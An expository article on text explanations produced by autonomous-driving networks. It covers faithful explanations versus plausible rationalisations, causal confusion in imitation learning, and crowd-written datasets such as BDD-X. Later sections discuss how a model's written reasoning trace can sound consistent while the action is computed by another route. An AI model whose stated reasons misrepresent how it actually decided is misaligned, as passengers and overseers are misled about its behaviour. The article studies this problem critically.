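# Textual justifications for autonomous driving policies: faithful explanation and rationalisation

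## Driving networks and the sentences that explain them

A textual justification is a sentence that gives a reason for something a self-driving car has done, such as "because the light is red". Some driving networks produce these sentences as they drive, along with the steering and speed. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) made what they believed was the first attempt to do this with a deep network that drives from a stream of camera images. More recent models use a single network for both driving and language.

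It is easy to write a sensible explanation of a car's action without knowing what caused it. When a car brakes with a red light in view, any onlooker would write "because the light is red", whatever in the network set off the braking. A passenger who reads that sentence cannot tell whether it describes what determined the action or just gives the reason a person would find natural.

### The driving policy

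*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, describes the classic design for a self-driving car as a chain of hand-engineered modules. One module finds the other cars, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and so on through to control of the pedals. An end-to-end driving policy replaces this chain with one trained network. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) defines such a policy as a self-contained system that maps sensor input, such as front-camera images, directly to driving actions.

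Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network of this kind at NVIDIA. It turned raw pixels from a single front camera into steering commands, and its only training signal was a human driver's steering angle, with no lane labels. The network learned its own internal features for the road. This is convenient for engineers, but the features have no names, which makes it hard to explain why the car swerved.

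The training method is imitation learning, here in its simplest form, behavioural cloning. Recorded human drives supply pairs: what the camera showed, and what the driver did. The network computes its own action for each recorded moment, and training adjusts its parameters to shrink the gap. In the 2018 system the core of the error was

$$\sum_t \left[(a_t-\hat a_t)^2+(c_t-\hat c_t)^2\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the human's acceleration at time $t$, $c_t$ is the human's change of course, and the hats mark the network's predictions. Nothing in this sum rewards braking for the right reason. Take two networks, one that brakes at red signals and one that brakes at the glowing tail lights of the car in front. On every recorded frame that contains both, they can earn the same score.

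Kim and colleagues' policy took as input the four latest camera frames, sampled ten times a second and shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels, along with navigation information and measurements of the car's own motion. These additional inputs matter in a city because the car's speed is hard to judge from a still image, and no image shows whether the driver means to turn left at a junction. The policy's outputs were acceleration and change of course. Many later policies instead output a trajectory, a sequence of future positions, and a conventional controller works out the pedal and wheel movements needed to follow it.

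### From pixels to a sentence

A convolutional network applies small filters to an image in successive layers and outputs a coarse grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers that summarises one patch of the scene. In the 2018 system, the grid had 12 rows and 20 columns, with 64 numbers per cell. The rest of the network received these 240 lists instead of the pixels.

An attention map assigns each of those cells a weight, and the weights sum to one. The network multiplies every cell's list $x_i$ by its weight $\alpha_i$ and adds up the results:

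$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{240}\alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{240}\alpha_i=1$$

If the cell with the traffic light has a weight of 0.7 and the other 239 cells share the remaining 0.3, then $y$, which the next layer receives, consists mostly of traffic-light features. The network computes new weights for every frame. When the weights are drawn over the image as a heat map, a bright patch only marks a region that could have influenced the action, even though the map looks a lot like an explanation.

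The early systems generated sentences with a recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory). The network produces one word at a time and carries an internal state, another list of numbers, from each step to the next. At each step it receives the previous word and some image features, and it returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The system picks a word, feeds it back in, and repeats until the network produces an end marker. The network learns these probabilities from human sentences in the training data, so it can predict much of a sentence from common wording alone. After "because the light is", the word "red" is likely for any stopped car, even if the network doesn't use the part of the image that shows the light.

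A vision-language-action model (VLA) does both jobs in one network. As Jiang and colleagues outline it, a vision encoder converts the camera images into numerical features, a pretrained language model combines these with text such as "turn left at the next intersection", and an action decoder converts the result into controls or a trajectory. Some VLAs also write out a chain of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues see it as an advantage that these models can put their internal rationale into words for later checking, but it is disputed whether the words give the model's real rationale.

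### What the car did, and why

The standard training text for this work comes from the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X), in which people who watched dashcam videos wrote down what the driver did and why. One annotator wrote:

- Description: "The car pulls over to the left side of the street"
- Justification: "to avoid a large pothole on the right."

Anyone with the car's motion log can check the description. The justification is true only if there was a pothole on the right and the driver moved over because of it, meaning that the car would not have moved over if the tarmac had been smooth. No log records that last condition, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise.

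Justifications are also more varied than descriptions. Kim and colleagues counted 906 distinct words in the training descriptions and 1,668 in the training justifications. A writer has few ways to say that a car slows down but many possible reasons to give for it.

### Scoring the sentence

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly score generated text by its overlap with text that people wrote. Three scores recur.

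Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU for machine translation in *Bleu* (2002). Its premise, as Papineni puts it in *Machine Translation Evaluation* (2002), is that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. For each $n$, usually from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the fraction of n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in the machine's sentence that also occur in the human reference. It then combines the fractions and lowers the score if the machine's sentence is too short.

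Suppose the human wrote "because the light is red" and the machine wrote "because the light is green". Four of the five single words match, three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two quadruples. The version known as BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean:

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.67$$

That is a high score for an explanation that gives the opposite reason. The correct explanation, "Since it must wait for the signal", shares only the word "the" with the reference and scores zero. Such errors partly average out over a large body of text, and Papineni reported correlations with human judgment of 0.94 to 0.99 for translation. But the correlation is poor for single sentences, as Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh point out in *CIDEr* (2014).

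METEOR, from Banerjee and Lavie's *METEOR* (2005), matches single words and accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, so "automobile" can now count as "car". It gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra words, and it lowers the score when the matches are scattered. However, "green" still counts as only one mismatched word out of five.

CIDEr, which Vedantam and colleagues designed for image captions, gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset. The rarity factor is the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose human captions contain the n-gram. If "pothole" turned up in the references for 10 clips out of 10,000, its factor would be $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, while a word found in the references for every clip would get $\ln 1=0$. Each sentence thereby becomes a vector $g^n$ of weighted counts, and the score is the average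 cosine similarity between the machine's sentence $c$ and the $m$ human sentences $s_j$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

CIDEr then averages the scores for $n=1$ to $4$. Driving papers often use a variant, CIDEr-D, that is harder to inflate with padding or repetition and multiplies the score by ten. Kim and colleagues also report it as a percentage, so their maximum is 1,000. One version of their system scored 69.5 for justifications and 215.8 for descriptions. On BLEU-4, which has a maximum of 100, it scored 7.3 and 32.3. Part of the gap between justifications and descriptions must come from the freedom people have in wording a reason, so a low score on a justification is weak evidence that the justification is wrong.

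Vedantam and colleagues stated that CIDEr measures how human-like a sentence is, and that people often prefer a sentence other than the most typical one. Human-likeness has a more serious limitation for driving, because the reference sentence comes from someone who watched the video. A generator with no connection to the driving policy could match that sentence word for word and get full marks on all three scores, even if the policy had braked for something else.

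### Scoring the drive

For trajectories the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between corresponding points of two paths. With $T$ points $p_t$ on one path and $q_t$ on the other,

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-q_t\rVert$$

Suppose the policy plans to drive straight and be 10 metres ahead after one second and 20 metres ahead after two. The human driver was the same distances ahead but had drifted 1 metre to the left at the first point and 3 metres at the second. The errors are 1 metre and 3 metres, so the ADE, which is their average, is 2 metres.

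If the human had drifted to the right, the ADE would be the same, even though one side might be an empty lane and the other a row of cyclists. A policy that waits behind a parked van also scores badly against a human who drove round it, even if both choices were fine. ADE compares only positions, so, like the training error, it does not measure the reasons for a choice. The same formula can also compare two plans from one policy, before and after somebody changes its input or its text.

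### Birds, questions and a defence programme

The problem of explanations that sound convincing but are unconnected to the network's decision first arose with photographs of birds, before the driving work. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) took a network that recognised 200 North American bird species and added an LSTM, which received the image features and the predicted species and completed the sentence after "because". They wanted text that distinguished the species from others. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, but only the grebe has a red eye. They therefore rewarded the generator with the probability that a second network, given only the sentence, assigned to the correct species. Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the output of five model variants on 91 images. The full model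 ranked best, with a modest lead over a plain image describer (mean rank 2.78 against 3.11).

The reward measures whether the sentence identifies the bird, not whether the classifier used the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation. An *introspection* explanation describes how the model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), while a *justification* explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose the second as more useful to non-experts. In one of their checks, they gave the generator a photograph of another species with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured bird, and it mentioned colours that were not in the picture. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) later warned more generally in *Grounding Visual Explanations* that a model may learn to cite whatever is typical of a class "without even looking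 at the image".

Another weakness of the bird sentences was that the people who wrote them were describing birds and had not been asked for reasons. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected people's reasons for answers to questions about images and for labels of human activities. Their model chose an answer, then generated a reason from the image, the question and that answer. When the model was trained on these reasons, judges rated 45.1% of its explanations for question answers as equal to or better than the human ones, compared with 34.5% when it was trained on descriptions.

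The model by Park and colleagues had two attention maps, one behind the answer and one behind the reason. They compared both with regions that people had marked as the evidence. For activities, the map behind the reason had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human marks, while the map behind the answer had 0.01. They correctly presented this as a gain in pointing at evidence, and it also means that the reason matched human judgment about the picture far better than the answer did. An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), says that a model need not attend to the same evidence when it decides and when it justifies.

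Park and colleagues, however, found that explanations did carry information about the model. They asked people to guess whether the model had identified an activity correctly, without showing them its prediction. People were right 51.5% of the time with no explanation and 80.5% of the time with the text and the map. But the generator received the predicted answer as an input, and a sentence about vacuuming reveals that the model chose "vacuuming". People could therefore learn the model's answer without learning how the model reached it.

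The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported the 2018 driving system through its broader Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, launched in 2016. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme sought models that are easier to explain but perform as well, and that help users predict how a system will behave. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants recalled that the explanations had to work for users as well as developers. Two of the driving system's authors, Zeynep Akata and Trevor Darrell, had also contributed to the work on birds and question answering.

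Kim and colleagues wanted explanations that went beyond justification in the bird-classifier sense. A car's passengers need to anticipate what it will do next, so the sentence has to draw on the state of the network that drives. But Kim and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can write down the controller's own reasons as training text. The only sentences available to train an introspective explainer came from onlookers, who could not see inside the network.

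## What makes a stated reason faithful, plausible or a rationalisation

A car is slowing down on the approach to a junction. The signal is red, the car in front has its brake lights on, and the car itself has been losing speed for the past second. Someone watching the dashcam video writes "because the light is red". Suppose that any one of three driving policies could be at the controls, and that all three would output the same gentle braking at this moment:

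- Policy A responds to the red light.
- Policy B responds to the brake lights of the car in front.
- Policy C mostly continues its own recent deceleration.

The person watching has no access to the policies and would write the same sentence for all three. The light is red, so the sentence is true of the scene, but it gives the cause of the braking only for policy A.

### Telling the three policies apart

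In an intervention, a tester changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and records the result. Here the tester could edit the video frames and the motion data before feeding them to each policy.

| Change to the input | Policy A (light) | Policy B (brake lights) | Policy C (own motion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light becomes green | drives on | brakes | brakes |
| Brake lights ahead go off | brakes | drives on | brakes |
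| Past motion becomes steady speed | brakes | brakes | drives on |

The rest has to stay fixed because the three causes are linked. The car in front is braking because of the light, and the human driver who made the recording slowed down for the same reason. If the whole scene were replayed with a green light, nobody would brake and all three policies would drive on, so the test couldn't tell them apart. The tester has to turn the signal green while the brake lights stay on and the motion data still show a slowing car.

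Real policies may also use several cues at once. Suppose a policy brakes whenever it detects a red light or brake lights. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so a tester who removes them only one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would show that they did.

### Policies that copy their own motion

Researchers have documented behaviour like Policy C's for years. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate the problem with a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. This fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the indicator is an effect of braking. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked out. De Haan and colleagues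 call this problem causal misidentification, and its telltale symptom is that extra information makes the driving worse.

A record of past motion can do the same harm as the dashboard indicator. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game GTA-V that compared two policies, identical except that only one was given the car's past positions. That policy predicted held-out human driving better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though with a wide spread).

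Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of this in a driving simulator and called it the inertia problem. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light almost always stays stopped in the next instant, so low speed is correlated with not accelerating. Their policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

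The link is hard to break because copying the previous action is almost always right. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that just repeats the driver's previous action gets every time step right except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle, but on the road it would never set off. The experiments used six simulated robots instead of cars. In all six, the trained policy's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's next action was from the expert's past actions.

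Hiding the speedometer doesn't solve this, because a policy can work out its previous action from two successive frames. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same point and notes that "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" are all names for this problem. To expose policy C, a tester would have to replace the earlier frames as well as the motion data.

Standard benchmarks can hide this habit. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that planners using only the car's own motion could reach state-of-the-art scores on nuScenes, a common test set of recorded drives. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, explain that the future path in such recordings depends heavily on how the car was already moving. They built a benchmark that pairs one recorded history with several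 destinations, such as one that requires a left turn and another straight ahead, so that no single path is right for all of them.

Models that write out their reasoning can share this dependence. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) removed one input at a time from such a model on 120 clips. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning changed it even less. For steering, the cameras mattered considerably more relative to the motion record. Because the model was trained with a motion record, some of the large change may come from the unfamiliar input rather than normal reliance on the record. Even so, a policy could realistically resemble C for braking and something else for steering.

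### Introspective explanation and rationalisation

Kim and colleagues sort explanations by where they come from. An introspective explanation is based on the system's internal state and represents the causal relationship between its input and its behaviour. A rationalisation justifies the behaviour after the fact. Kim and colleagues thought rationalisations could help people accept self-driving cars, but would be less useful for predicting what a car will do or telling it what they want.

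By this division the spectator's sentence is a rationalisation for all three policies, including policy A, where it happens to be right.

The definition of introspective explanation requires that the text draw on the internal state and that it identify the cause correctly. A text can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, policy B follows the brake lights, but its internal features may well encode the traffic light too, even if the braking doesn't depend on it. If a text generator reads those features and is trained on spectators' sentences, training would reward it for picking out the light and writing "because the light is red". The text would then come from the controller's internal state and still be wrong about why the controller braked.

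An explanation can draw partly on the controller's internal state. The model that Kim and colleagues used to represent rationalisation still received the controller's predicted acceleration and course. It lacked only the constraint that would have tied its attention map to the controller's.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of any explanation, whatever its source. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. "Because the light is red" is plausible for all three policies but faithful only for policy A. A faithful explanation for policy C would be "because the car was already slowing down", which a passenger would find odd and probably alarming.

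They single out text generators trained on human explanations as systems that favour plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. The driving explainers fit this description well. They also argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its output wouldn't need the explanation. Human-written reference answers are unsuitable for similar reasons, since they record what people think the model ought to do. On this view, both the word-overlap scores and the human ratings in the driving literature measure plausibility. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this fairly openly, describing the benefit of tying text to the controller as better plausibility from a human perspective.

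Helping a user perform a task isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

A reason can be true of the scene but false of the policy, as it is for policy B, or the other way round. Suppose policy A brakes for a red neon sign that its network classifies as a traffic light. The reason "because the light is red" is false of the scene but close to the truth about the policy, and an engineer would learn more from it than from a correct description of the street. Jacovi and Goldberg object to grading explanations against human answers partly because explanations must also cover a model's mistakes.

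The spectator's sentence about policy A is faithful because it gives the actual cause, but it is correct only by coincidence. The spectator would have given the same sentence for the same video if B or C had been driving, so the spectator's method is no guide to the policy. Swapping the policy while keeping the video is therefore a good test of an explainer. If the sentences never change, they contain no information about which policy is driving.

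Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One of them, the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. A, B and C make the same decision on the recorded clip, so an explainer that correctly gave three different reasons would fail this test, while the spectator would pass.

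The assumption seems more plausible if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, including edited images, because the three policies would then make different predictions. But nobody can test every input, and two networks could still compute identical outputs through different internal steps. Jacovi and Goldberg presented the assumption as one that researchers were relying on and left the debate about its validity for later.

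### When no short reason exists

Each policy so far has had a cause that can be stated in one sentence. A fourth policy might brake because of a weighted sum of several hundred features, such as redness high in the image, a shrinking patch of road, the texture of the tarmac and the car's own deceleration. No single edit would stop it from braking, and "because the light is red" would be partly true. Jacovi and Goldberg note that nobody knows which model decisions map onto human-readable concepts at all.

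They conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and propose degrees of faithfulness instead. An explanation leaves out part of the process it explains, so critics can always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on. If a policy used traffic lights by day and brake lights by night, an explainer that always cited the traffic light would be reliable only by day, and its users would need to know that.

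Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is sensible, but it requires a way to measure it, and the available measures don't always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these measures as an open problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models. The training text is also a problem for the fourth policy. Annotators of driving videos had to enter a justification for every action, so a generator trained on those justifications has no examples in which the right answer is that no short reason exists.

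### Rationalising on purpose

Some researchers think rationalisation is a reasonable goal. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that an artificial agent should explain its behaviour as if a human had performed it. They argued that such explanations are easy for non-experts to follow, quick enough for real-time use, and good for rapport. They acknowledged that the text need not reflect the agent's true decision process, and that people who need accuracy may also need other tools.

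Their agent played *Frogger*, an arcade game about crossing a busy road. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, and the researchers built a grammar from their remarks to generate training sentences. A network then learned to translate each move into a sentence. The network received the move, the layout of the board and the agent's position before and after the move, but nothing about how the agent had valued its options.

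Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 people three robots that acted identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People ranked the rationalising robot highest for satisfaction. One participant liked being able to get into the robot's mind, although the rationalisations could not reveal how the robot chose its actions.

The proposal rests on the observation that people don't always have conscious access to their own reasons either. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and strongly favoured the right-most pair. When asked why, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett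 and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with shared theories about what usually causes it, and so give much the same reasons that an onlooker would guess.

If they were right, asking drivers for their own reasons would not fully solve the problem with explanations written by spectators, because a driver can guess at his own reasons just as a spectator would. But their finding is a poor defence of rationalisation. It shows that a fluent, sincere reason can be wrong and that listeners have no way of noticing. A network is also easier to investigate than a shopper, since engineers can record its internal state and rerun the same moment with a different input.

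Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. A passenger who has heard policy B explain its stops with "because the light is red" will expect it to stop at the next red light, but it will drive through if no car is in front. Rationalisation seems harmless in a game if the players know that the explanations may not be faithful, but it seems hard to defend in a vehicle whose passengers don't know this.

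### Readout and mediator

The text can also be either a readout or a mediator. A readout is generated from the policy's state and has no effect on the action. A mediator is generated before the action, and the policy uses it to compute the action.

Readouts and mediators need different tests. A readout could accurately explain why a policy braked, because it is generated from the policy's internal state, even though editing it never changes the driving, by construction. The right test for a readout is to change what the policy responds to and check that the sentence changes with it. For a supposed mediator, the tester edits the text and watches the action. If the action changes in the way the new words imply, it depends on the text. Agreement in meaning between the words and the action is a weaker property that both a readout and a mediator can have.

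When a vision-language-action model writes a reason before it acts, that reason may or may not affect the action. The part that computes the trajectory usually receives the camera images as well as the text, and may not use the text.

A stated reason can mediate the action and still misdescribe the scene. A version of policy B could write "the light is red" whenever it detects brake lights ahead, and then brake because of that text. Changing the text to "the light is green" would make the car drive on, so the action does depend on the text. But the text refers to a traffic light, when what the policy detected was brake lights.

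Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, also distinguish functional from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. For example, training on written reasons might improve the visual features that a network uses to steer, even if the sentences themselves don't influence the steering. Faithful reasoning can also make the driving worse, as when a policy writes "the light is red" at a neon sign and brakes because of that sentence.

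### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues turn the idea of a mediator into a formal definition. Let $o$ be the observation (images and the car's motion), $a$ the planned trajectory, and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ the successive steps of the reasoning trace. An ordinary reasoning model produces them with probability

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(a\mid z,o)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi(z_k\mid z_{<k},o)$$

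The observation appears in every factor, so each step, and the trajectory itself, can depend on the images directly. In the ideal case each stage receives only the one before it:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\;\prod_{k=2}^{K}p(z_k\mid z_{k-1})\;p(a\mid z_K)$$

The planner first describes the scene, then justifies a manoeuvre, and finally selects a pair of labels called a meta-action, such as "stop" for speed and "lane keeping" for steering.

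A policy is mechanistically faithful if its trace causally mediates the action. Formally, replace step $k$ with some other text $z_k'$ and let the model carry on from there. The result must satisfy

$$p\big(a\mid do(z_k=z_k'),\,o,\,z_{<k}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z_k')}\big[p(a\mid z_K)\big]$$

The notation $do(z_k=z_k')$ means that the tester sets the step by hand. The left side is the distribution of trajectories that the policy then produces, with the images and earlier steps still in place. The right side is the distribution it would produce if everything reached the trajectory through the replaced text. If the two are equal, the images and earlier steps have no separate effect on the trajectory. In Foutter and colleagues' example, the tester overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", and the policy must then turn right even though the images originally implied going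 straight.

This is a very demanding standard for driving. The label "stop" is the same whether the stop line is 15 metres away or 40, so a trajectory that depended on the label alone could not be planned to end at the line. A usable planner has to get the distance from the images or from a much richer text. If it uses short labels, it will therefore fail the definition even when its actions match every label. A more realistic standard is the looser kind of dependence, in which changing the words changes the action as their meaning implies.

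The definition also excludes accurate readouts. A sentence that correctly reports policy A's response to the light is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it doesn't meet this definition because the policy doesn't use the sentence to choose its action.

Since testing this requires controlled interventions, which are impractical as a training goal, Foutter and colleagues also use a behavioural notion of faithfulness that looks only at the traces and actions a policy produces. They check five pairs for consistency of meaning: image and scene description, description and justification, justification and meta-action, meta-action and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. Writing $R(u,v)=1$ if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 if it isn't, the score for a whole trace $\tau$ is

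$$\mathcal{F}(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}R(u,v)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of five pairs. One mismatch brings the score to zero. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a model trained to estimate these verdicts.

### Does mechanistic faithfulness imply consistent text?

Foutter and colleagues intend Proposition 1 to connect the two notions. They assume that $R$ is oracular, meaning its verdicts are always right, and claim that every trace from a mechanistically faithful policy is then consistent ($\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{F}(\tau)]=1$). In the proof sketch, they assert that for neighbouring steps the probability $p(z_k\mid z_{k-1})$ "directly realizes the semantic relation". For justification and trajectory, the only pair that isn't adjacent, they argue that the trajectory depends on the justification only through the meta-action, so everything relevant in the trajectory is traceable to the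 justification.

The first part assumes that text which causes an action also matches it in meaning, but the definition doesn't ensure this. Suppose a policy always turns right after writing "turn left", and left after writing "turn right". If one label is overwritten with the other, the trajectory switches sides, as the equation predicts from $p(a\mid z_K)$. The text fully controls the action, so the policy is mechanistically faithful. But a right turn is not consistent with "turn left", so $R=0$ for that pair and $\mathcal{F}(\tau)=0$ at every turn. The proposition is therefore false as a statement about the equation.

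The proposition can be made to hold in two ways. The first is to equate consistency with traceability, as Foutter and colleagues do in one sentence. The right turn is traceable to the words "turn left", so the backwards policy would count as consistent. But then $R$ is no longer what their critic estimates, which is whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. The second is to add the missing assumption that each stage produces only outputs consistent in meaning with its input, which their "turn right" example suggests they had in mind. The proposition then holds for neighbouring steps almost by definition.

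Even with that assumption, the justification and the trajectory can still be inconsistent with each other when each is consistent with the meta-action. Suppose the justification is "the light is red, so brake gently", the meta-action is "stop", and the trajectory is an emergency stop. Both the justification and the trajectory fit the meta-action, which doesn't specify how hard to brake, but an emergency stop is not gentle braking.

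A less artificial counterexample is a policy that misclassifies a red light as green, writes "the signal is green", infers that the way is clear, and drives through. Every step follows from the text before it, and the equation holds. The trace scores zero because its scene description doesn't match the image, yet it explains very well why the car ran the light. The added assumption would stop such a policy from counting as faithful, but it would also make faithfulness require correct perception.

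A mismatch can occur because the action bypassed the text, because the policy misread the scene, or because it uses words in a nonstandard way, so a mismatch doesn't prove a bypass. It is still a good reason for a passenger not to take the words at face value.

The converse of the proposition also fails, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, because a policy can write fully consistent traces while computing the action by some other route. Suppose each of the three braking policies had a text generator that wrote "the signal is red", "the car must stop for the red light" and "stop, lane keeping". Every pair would be consistent, because the light is red and the car is slowing, so all three policies would score 1. The labelling rules behind Foutter and colleagues' planner's training text would even encourage this result, since a labeller has to consider red signals before vehicles ahead and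 use the first category that fits. If the text were then overwritten with "the light is green, maintain speed" and A, B and C all kept braking, this would show that the original text had no part in the action, even though it was true for policy A.

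## Datasets of reasons written by those who watched the drive

Networks learn to explain driving from recorded drives in which each action is paired with a reason. In most of these datasets, a crowd worker, a hired annotator or, more recently, a language model supplied the reasons after watching the recording. A few projects have asked the drivers for their own reasons.

### How crowd workers wrote BDD-X

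Kim and colleagues built BDD-X from 6,984 dashcam videos in the Berkeley DeepDrive collection, more than 77 hours in all. Each video is about 40 seconds long and was filmed from behind the car's front mirror. Most show city driving, by day and night and in varied weather. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, marked over 26,000 actions in the videos, three to four per video.

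The workers had to know American traffic rules and pass a qualification test. Each worker imagined being a driving instructor and wrote what the driver was doing and why. For every action, the worker entered a start time, an end time, a description in one box and a justification in another. In trial runs, the separate boxes had helped people understand the task. Kim and colleagues inspected some of the results by hand.

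*X-Blocks* (2026), which analyses 16,392 of these explanations, lists the instructor's perspective as one reason BDD-X is still so widely used. But that perspective also affects what "because" means. An instructor who says "slow down because there's a school" is giving the rule that makes slowing down correct. The instructor's sentence would fit whether the driver in the video slowed for the school or only because the car in front did.

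The workers could pause and rewind while they looked for activities that were "interesting and justifiable". This criterion probably excluded some actions that a spectator couldn't explain, such as a driver slowing to read house numbers. Rewinding also let the workers explain an action after seeing how the scene ended. If a car braked and a pedestrian stepped out two seconds later, a worker could cite the pedestrian even if the driver had braked for something else.

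A few subjects dominate the justifications. Forms of the word "traffic" occur 7,486 times and forms of "light" 6,116 times, but "pedestrian" occurs only 649 times, so it appears in at most one justification in forty. Some workers went well beyond what the camera showed. One wrote that a car had stopped beside a line of parked cars because there was nowhere to park and another car ahead was double-parked too. The worker was guessing that the driver wanted to park.

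### Two spectators, one video

Kim and colleagues had no access to the drivers' thoughts, so they compared viewers' annotations with each other. Two workers annotated each of 998 training videos, and in 72% of the videos their action counts differed by less than three. That is a loose standard when the average video has three or four actions, since one worker could mark two and the other four and still meet it.

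Intersection over union measured how well the marked intervals lined up in time. It is the time that both intervals cover, divided by the time that at least one of them covers. If one worker marks seconds 10 to 20 and another marks seconds 12 to 22, the intervals share 8 seconds out of 12, which gives 0.67. The average in BDD-X was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

Where this overlap was above 0.5, Kim and colleagues compared the two workers' texts using CIDEr, a word-overlap score that gives rare phrases more weight. Descriptions scored 142.60, compared with 39.40 for text chosen at random, and justifications scored 97.49, compared with 28.39. Two people who watch the same moment therefore give much more similar reasons than chance would produce.

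Some of this similarity comes from the action alone, because anyone who has just written "the car stops" is quite likely to mention a red light. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues took 165 intervals for which both workers had written identical descriptions. The two workers' justifications for the same interval scored 200.72 against each other, while a justification taken from a different video with the same description still scored 136.72.

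The 64-point difference is good evidence that the workers' reasons reflect the particular scene and not just the usual reason for the action. But the borrowed justifications, written about a different video, still earned about two thirds of the full score. The actions were common ones, such as "the car slows down", so the proportion may be lower for unusual actions. A text generator given only the car's action can therefore match human reasons fairly well, at least when the action is common.

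The study shows that spectators are consistent, but not that they are right about the driver. Both workers saw the same video and presumably had similar ideas about why people brake, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If a driver pulled over to answer the phone, both might blame a delivery van up ahead. The text scores also exclude moments that only one worker marked, so disagreement about whether something needed explaining doesn't lower them.

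### From spectator to driver, and from driver to network

Kim and colleagues call their training sentences post hoc rationalisations because observers, not the drivers, wrote them. They thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to collect data in which drivers justified all their actions. They defend the data by arguing that visible evidence reflects the typical causes of human driving. For example, a right-turn sign explains why the driver turned right, even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking.

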